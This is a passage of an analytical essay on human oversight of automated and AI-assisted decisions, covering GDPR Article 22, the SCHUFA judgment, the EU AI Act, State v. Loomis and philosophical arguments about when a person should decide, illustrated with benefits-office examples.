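Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

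Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid these rules by having someone click "approve" as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK rewrote its version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement".

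The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that the decision was the lender's. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan.

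The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when it agrees, carries out or ends a contract with the person. It reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The GDPR uses "decision" in a broad sense, which can include the result of a calculation.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by automated means.
3. Lenders who received a low score nearly always refused, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.
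4. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The fourth step is the most important in the judgment because it closes a gap between the company that understands the score and the company that acts on it. The test also depends on what people do with a score rather than what they are formally free to do. If caseworkers suspended nearly every payment that a supplier's score flagged, the supplier could not defend itself just by pointing out that the caseworkers had an override form.

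The test has two weaknesses. First, the Court gave no figure for what counts as drawing strongly on a score, and people may often agree with a score because they have checked it and found it accurate. Second, SCHUFA makes a supplier's duties depend on how its customers behave, which the supplier may be unable to observe. The supplier could address this by requiring customers to report how often they depart from its score.

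In a later case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the Court held that people affected by such a decision are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough. Telling them how much the result would have changed if their data had been different might be enough, and this is close to what the man in the hostel needed to know about his address.

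These rules may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them after the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 22 of the GDPR mainly restricts decisions made without a person, while the EU AI Act regulates what a person needs when she takes part in the decision. The Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Those rules would almost certainly cover a tool that recommends suspending benefit payments.

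Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

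Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover some workplace features much better than others.

| Workplace feature | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Authority to override | The system must allow it, and the overseer must have the authority. No express ban on penalising overrides |
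| Time and caseload | Only the general duty to give "necessary support" |
| Independent information | The overseer must be able to interpret the output. No general duty to supply other evidence |
| Training | Required, without a minimum standard |
| Named decision-maker | The deployer must assign oversight to particular people |
| Written reasons | Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation. Overseers need not record why they agreed |
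| Audits | The deployer must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. No general duty to check officials' decisions |

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period.

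In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find it odd that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias when its causes also lie in a system's design and in the place where people use it. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it does not decide how long a caseworker has for each case. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that the duty is easy to enforce, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of just requiring awareness of it. They mainly propose that the technical standards that will fill in the Act's details should refer to current research on how people use AI advice.

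This criticism fits the evidence on training. An overseer can be fully aware of automation bias and still show it, so a supplier could comply with the letter of the duty without improving any decisions. A more useful standard would require a result. For example, before an office bought a fraud score, the supplier could be required to show that caseworkers with a normal caseload rejected most of the wrong recommendations that testers had planted. An inspector could check that result, but could hardly check whether a caseworker was aware of her own bias at a given moment.

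Unlike training, Article 14 makes the lack of a working override a defect in the product, and Article 26 makes an overseer's lack of authority a failure by her employer. If the Act covered the tool, an employee in Lynch's position could argue that a target tied to the tool's forecast had deprived her of authority. A court would have to decide whether "authority" means formal permission to override the tool or the practical freedom to do so.

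### Warnings to judges in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a different approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges arising from a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the trial judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, because the company kept its method secret and he could not challenge the score's accuracy.

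The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores do not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required judges to state other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must carry written warnings that the company keeps its method secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest the tool may rate minority offenders too high, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers did not design it for sentencing.

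Wisconsin's warnings are more specific than a general reminder about automation bias, and a judge might not otherwise learn the information in the last two. But the warnings include no guidance on what to do with that information. A judge who learns that the tool may overestimate the risk posed by some defendants still does not know by how much, or whether this defendant is one of them. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) made a similar objection and added that the warnings do not address the pressure on judges to use such tools.

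The duty to state independent reasons is stronger, though it depends on judges knowing what influenced their decisions. The trial judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but participants in Krügel and colleagues' study said much the same about advice that had demonstrably influenced many of them. A judge who has already seen a score can also usually find other facts in the file that support it. Having the judge write down a provisional sentence before he reads the COMPAS section would test the claim better than asking him afterwards.

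### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks these rules can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, others require that officials keep their discretion, and others try to make human involvement meaningful, for example through training or explanations. He argues that the evidence gives little reason to expect people to do what these policies require, because people follow bad advice, override good advice and add their own biases.

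Green also concludes that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer every criticism of its algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. He says the rules also shift blame from the officials who chose the algorithm, and the company that sold it, to the employee who uses it. If he is right, giving the caseworker an approve button protects her managers more than it protects claimants.

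He proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm must first justify using one for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public or its representatives then review this justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if they approve. This puts the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed. It would have helped in the nH Predict dispute, where the company had already used the tool on patients who have spent three years trying to find out how it works.

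In a public review, a council may know little about error rates, and it may approve a harsh tool because claimants are unpopular. The council also approves the tool only once, while caseloads and targets change every year. A fraud score approved when staff had twenty minutes per claim could become dangerous if a manager cut the time to ten.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's evidence mainly counts against vague duties. A law that only requires a person to review the decision does encourage rubber-stamping, but a law could also specify how much evidence the reviewer must see, forbid penalties for overriding, require regular audits and make the employer liable if any of this is missing. Blame would then shift towards the people who control the conditions of the review. In a related argument, *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (Laux, 2024) accepts that overseers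 are fallible and sometimes have bad incentives, and borrows principles from democratic government, such as justification and accountability, to limit the damage.

The reply answers the charge about blame better than the one about legitimacy. A specific duty on the employer gives the caseworker a defence and the claimant someone else to pursue. But an agency that complied with every detail could still have bought a bad tool, and its compliance would make the tool look better than it was. Only a test of whether the reviewers catch errors would rule this out, and Green's first stage already requires one. The two positions therefore differ less about what a good rule contains than about whether the agency must prove its case before it starts using the tool.

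Workplace rules and laws both have to account for how good an arrangement can look on paper. By its own account, naviHealth gave the final decision to licensed doctors, trained them for eight to twelve weeks and forbade anyone else to deny care, and UnitedHealth had a board to review its AI. This arrangement would score well on most lists of safeguards. If the former employees' account is accurate, one line in a performance document undid much of it. A rule against measuring staff by how closely their decisions match a tool's output would address that line, and an inspector could enforce the rule by reading the targets.

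## Whether a human should decide at all

Banning such targets, giving officials more time and auditing their work all cost money, and they are worth paying for only if it matters that a person decides. Some philosophers doubt that it always does. They think officials would be better off not having to make certain decisions, and that claimants might also be better off if a machine made fewer mistakes.

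### Sparing people tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80. Whichever she saves, she will still feel that she owed something to the other. Danaher takes this idea from Bernard Williams, who thought moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief. Someone who believes he married on a Friday drops the belief once he learns that the date was a Saturday, but if he gives up a summer in New York for a holiday in Aruba, he may go on wishing he had seen New York.

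Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas exist, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible or because the likely consequences show which duty matters more. Danaher thinks his argument survives this objection because people who are merely unsure how to rank two values will also keep wondering whether they chose rightly.

In his view, people cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that there was no conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the result. Denying the conflict rewards ignorance. Accepting responsibility can expose a person to harsh blame for a choice that had no right answer. Delegation moves the burden onto others, such as the content moderators who look at traumatic material so that Facebook's users don't have to. A machine does not suffer, so giving it the choice removes the burden instead of moving it. But this works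 only if nobody insists on holding a person responsible for the outcome.

An advisory system does little to relieve a caseworker of tragic choices. Suppose her office has one emergency grant left and two families need it. If a tool recommends one family and she has to approve the recommendation, she still turns the other family away. Most decisions to suspend benefits are not tragic choices, since whether a claimant has hidden income is a question of fact.

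The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegating does not reduce responsibility at all. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, he thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that people can be blameless for delegating a choice even when making it themselves would leave anyone with regrets. Two farmers who let an arbitrator divide a disputed field have done nothing wrong, whatever he decides. Danaher's reply is plausible, but somebody still has to decide how a machine weighs one patient's life against another's.

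Programming a system can even make such trade-offs harder to ignore, because developers may have to state them precisely. Danaher suggests that designers could sometimes leave them opaque, as human decision-makers often do. This is hard to reconcile with his own condition that people should delegate only if they are confident that the system deals with the moral trade-offs. Leaving them opaque would also prevent the family refused the grant from finding out why.

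A manager might also try to avoid blame for an ordinary spending cut by calling it a tragic choice and leaving it to a machine. Danaher recognises this danger and wants open discussion before anyone delegates a decision, as well as insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm.

### Sparing people wrongdoing

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) defend responsibility gaps even where no choice is tragic. In their main example, a government must let either officials or an AI system decide who qualifies for financial aid. Both are equally accurate, so the same number of people wrongly go without money. But if officials decide, some of them will also be responsible for wrongdoing, and Munch and colleagues think this is bad for the officials. Being responsible can lead to sanctions and a guilty conscience.

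They think it is also bad in itself, and adapt an example from the philosopher Victor Tadros to show this. In their version, your daughter Anna and a stranger called Dora have both died in a fight. One wrongfully attacked the other, who defended herself, and only you will ever see the evidence. You would still hope that Anna was not the attacker, although who did what can no longer affect her.

Munch and colleagues present this as one reason for automation, which other reasons may outweigh. It seems weak in a benefits office. Misjudging a bank transfer after reading the file carefully is very different from attacking someone, and few parents would think their daughter's life was worse because she had made such a mistake as an official. The argument fits careless or prejudiced officials better, but claimants have a much stronger reason to want such officials replaced than the officials themselves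 do.

Automation also deprives officials of the good of being responsible for right decisions. Munch and colleagues consider this objection and suppose that being responsible for a right decision is worth +10 and for a wrong one −10. Officials who are right four times in ten then average −2 per decision, which is worse than the zero that results when a machine decides and no one is responsible. But the same calculation favours human officials whenever they are right more than half the time. At 90 per cent accuracy they average +8, and the machine would be the better choice only if being responsible for a wrong decision were more than nine times as bad as being responsible for a right one is good. Munch and colleagues think wrong decisions can count for more, but they do not say how much more.

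Their case is stronger for someone like Maya, who had too little information to see that a suspension was wrong. They point out that an official who errs on misleading information through no fault of her own may suffer more than she deserves. Automation would spare Maya this, but so would giving her the bank records and enough time, which would also help the claimant.

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) questions whether the practice of blaming and praising people is worth protecting from AI. She considers it deeply flawed and thinks society can encourage responsible behaviour and pursue justice in other ways. Her view still would not excuse a manager who uses a fraud score to disguise a spending cut, because she thinks the people and agendas behind AI matter more than the opacity of the machines.

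### Fewer mistakes or a human decision-maker

A claimant may prefer the machine simply because it is right more often. If a tool is right on 90 per cent of claims and caseworkers on 80 per cent, the tool gets 1,000 of every 10,000 claims wrong and the caseworkers get 2,000 wrong. Knowing that a human made the mistake would be little comfort to someone among the extra thousand. The argument for rational deference also favours letting the machine decide when officials have nothing to add, and in the drone experiment accuracy rose only when people had no real choice left.

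There is little evidence about what affected people prefer. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. Whether to replace legislators is a different question from who should decide one's own benefits claim. Susienka also suspects that the poll answers partly reflect mistrust between people. She accepts that someone who has repeatedly faced biased treatment might prefer a machine.

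Even organizations that want people to stay in charge give considerable weight to accuracy. The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) recommends that when careful studies have shown a medical AI application to be better than conventional treatment, all the patients it could help must have access to it.

A tool that is more accurate than caseworkers overall can still be worse for some claimants. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 claimants have recently moved. Caseworkers decide 80 per cent of claims correctly in both groups, so they make 200 mistakes, 20 of them about people who have moved. The tool is correct for 95 per cent of the other claimants but only 45 per cent of those who have moved. It makes 100 mistakes in all, but 55 of them are about people who have moved. Those people could reasonably object to the tool, at least until the office found a way to send their claims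 to a caseworker.

Accuracy can also be a reason to keep the caseworker, because a caseworker who overrides the tool in the right cases makes fewer mistakes than the tool would alone.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka thinks something would be lost even if an AI system always reached the same conclusions as human experts. She is mainly concerned with high-stakes decisions by people who have special duties to those affected, such as judges and doctors. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

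1. Everyone deserves recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe people simply because they are human moral agents.
2. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires a person to bear its moral weight. She must endorse the decision for this particular individual, understand what it will mean for his life and take responsibility for it, even if it is correct.
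3. An AI system cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. A person who only reports the system's conclusion does not do it either.
5. Leaving such a decision to AI therefore denies the affected person respect, however accurate the system is.
6. In at least some high-stakes cases, this loss is serious enough to give people a right to a human decision.

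The second premise is the most important, and it puts Susienka at odds with Danaher. He thinks a terrible choice burdens the person who makes it, and that a machine could remove that burden. She thinks something is wrong if we make a life-changing decision about another person and feel nothing. Her premise is most convincing when one person deliberately imposes something on another, as when a judge sends someone to prison for life.

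One could accept the premise and still doubt the last step of the argument. A claimant might prefer a machine that pays him correctly to an official who takes him seriously but cuts off his income by mistake. Susienka allows that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she does not want to stop people from choosing an AI judge. So it seems that a person can give up the right to a human decision that she defends. She leaves public debate to settle which decisions that right covers.

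She also argues that people deserve a judgement about their own case, and that we can learn nothing about an individual from probabilities. The second claim is too strong, because a doctor who knows how similar patients fared has learned something relevant about her own patient. But the doctor would wrong that patient if she ignored what makes him different, just as a caseworker would wrong a claimant by ignoring their letter.

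This argument requires more than a nominal decision-maker. Susienka doubts that letting a person override the system would be enough, because people under pressure to conform would rarely do so and might end up in a moral crumple zone. The caseworker who approves everything on Friday afternoon has the power to decide, and her name is on the file. But she has not considered what any of the suspensions will do to the people concerned, and Maya could not have done so properly in five minutes.

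A person can bear the moral weight without disagreeing with the tool or checking every fact. Suppose a caseworker has good grounds to trust the tool about a claimant's income. She reads what the claimant has written about his rent, concludes that suspension is still right, and tells him so herself. She seems to meet Susienka's standard. An official who stamps forty paper files an hour fails it, even though no AI is involved. The argument therefore supports human decisions only where employers give people the time and information to make them.

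Susienka's second argument concerns the people who hand their decisions over. She thinks that having to apply a rule to individuals keeps us asking whether the rule is a good one. For example, a caseworker who tells a third family in a month that they have lost their rent money because a form was late may well ask her manager to change the rule. This is plausible, but we would need evidence to know whether officials do so more often than people who review automated decisions.

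### Human authorship

The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises Germany's government and parliament, asks whether a use of AI expands or diminishes human authorship, meaning people's ability to originate their own actions and guide them by principles they set themselves. In social services, it thinks AI can expand authorship by giving professionals better evidence for their intuitions, or diminish it if they adopt recommendations without checking them. The claimant's authorship matters too. Someone who works out with an official what help he needs may come to feel more capable of acting for himself, and he loses this if a score replaces the conversation.

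The Council also holds that responsibility cannot pass to machines, because only persons who act intentionally can bear it. It wants every technical process to end with a person who has the power to decide and is able and obliged to take responsibility. To discourage automatic agreement, it suggests examining whether officials should have to justify following a recommendation rather than departing from it. The Home Office reportedly applies the opposite rule to IPIC.

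The fact that machines cannot be responsible does not mean that a person must make each final decision. Whoever chose a fraud score and set its threshold could be responsible for everything the score leads to, much as legislators are responsible for a strict rule. The Council's concern for conversation with claimants is a better reason to involve a person in each case, but it applies only where the conversation matters.

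Its criterion can also give conflicting answers. A system that approved sound claims within a minute would give claimants more control over their lives and officials less control over their work. The Council wants decision-makers to consider who gains and who loses, but it offers no general rule for weighing one person's authorship against another's.

### Deciding in advance

People can also decide before the machine acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) developed this idea for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent would save her little time if she had to approve every reply, but if she looked only at overall patterns afterwards, she might discover too late that it had turned down most students who wanted supervision, even though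 each refusal looked reasonable.

Instead, she writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purpose, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter, and when it must hand a case back to her. She then inspects the agent's actions and revises the agenda. If the agent causes the kind of harm her role obliges her to guard against, she owes the people affected an answer even if she was not at fault, as the careful lorry driver does on Kiener's account.

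When an advisory system makes thousands of recommendations, a person who reviews every one has little time for each. A caseworker who sees only her own files may also never notice that the system gives higher scores to people who move. Written limits and regular inspections would help with both problems.

Suppose an office has 25 caseworkers who each handle 40 claims a week, at ten minutes per claim. The office could let its software continue payments on the 800 of those 1,000 claims that look soundest, but forbid it to suspend anyone. In the same total time, staff could spend 40 minutes on each of the 200 remaining claims and 20 minutes on each of 100 claims picked at random from the 800, to see how much fraud the office was missing. The system would no longer be advisory for the 800, but no claimant would lose money because of it.

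Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person who supervises one or more agents, and say that extending it to institutions would take further work. Their proposal therefore only partly applies to a benefits office, where legislators, managers and suppliers each write part of the agenda, so it is less clear who owes the claimant an answer.

Baum and colleagues also worry that their method could create an illusion of control. An office could publish detailed rules, hold monthly inspections and file every report without affecting what the software does. They think their framework makes this easier to detect but cannot prevent it. An outsider could change one of the rules and see whether the software behaved differently, or ask when an inspection last led to a revision. If a year of inspections had led to none, the rules might not have needed revising, but more likely the inspections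 were not thorough.

### Three kinds of decision

These positions conflict much more over some decisions than over others. Applied to three kinds, they imply roughly the following.

| Position | Routine factual classification | Contested value judgement | Irreversible harm to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danaher | No special reason to delegate | Delegate if the choice is tragic and the system reliable | The same |
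| Munch and colleagues | Weak reason to automate | Some reason, if officials would often do wrong | Stronger reason, but also a stronger need for someone to be responsible |
| Argument from accuracy | Use whatever makes fewest mistakes | Little guidance, as people disagree about what a mistake is | Use whatever makes fewest grave mistakes |
| Susienka | Little objection to AI | A person, if the stakes are high | A person who bears the moral weight |
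| German Ethics Council | AI, if it expands authorship | AI may inform people but not replace their moral judgement | A person with the power to decide |
| Baum and colleagues | Rules in advance and inspection afterwards | Rules that state the values and send unclear cases to a person | Rules that send every case to a person |

Reading the income on a payslip and comparing it with a legal limit is a routine classification. Nobody has a strong reason to insist that a person do it, as long as the claimant can reach someone who will correct an error. But the task is no longer routine if a family can lose its home because of a misread payslip.

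The disagreement is sharpest over contested values, as in the choice between two families who need the last grant. Comparing accuracy cannot settle whether a person or an AI system should choose, because there is no agreed right answer. A lottery would spare the caseworker the choice just as an AI system would, and both families could understand the procedure. Danaher accepts lotteries when the claims are evenly balanced but, when there are many factors to consider, prefers a machine that weighs reasons. Someone must then decide how much weight each factor gets, which is the same value judgement. People with the authority to make that judgement should do so openly and in advance, and leave any cases it does not settle to a caseworker or a lottery.

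When a suspension could lead to an eviction, an office could serve both accuracy and respect by stopping a payment only if a caseworker and the tool both judge the claim fraudulent. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, the tool is right about 90 per cent of both fraudulent and sound claims, the caseworker is right about 80 per cent of both, and their mistakes are independent. The tool alone would wrongly suspend 90 claimants and miss 10 frauds. Requiring both judgements would reduce wrongful suspensions to 18 but increase missed frauds to 28. Sparing 72 innocent people is worth missing 18 more frauds unless a missed fraud is more than four times as bad as a wrongful suspension. The caseworker would have to reach her own view before seeing the tool's recommendation. If she saw it first and usually followed it, most of those 72 people would still lose their payments.
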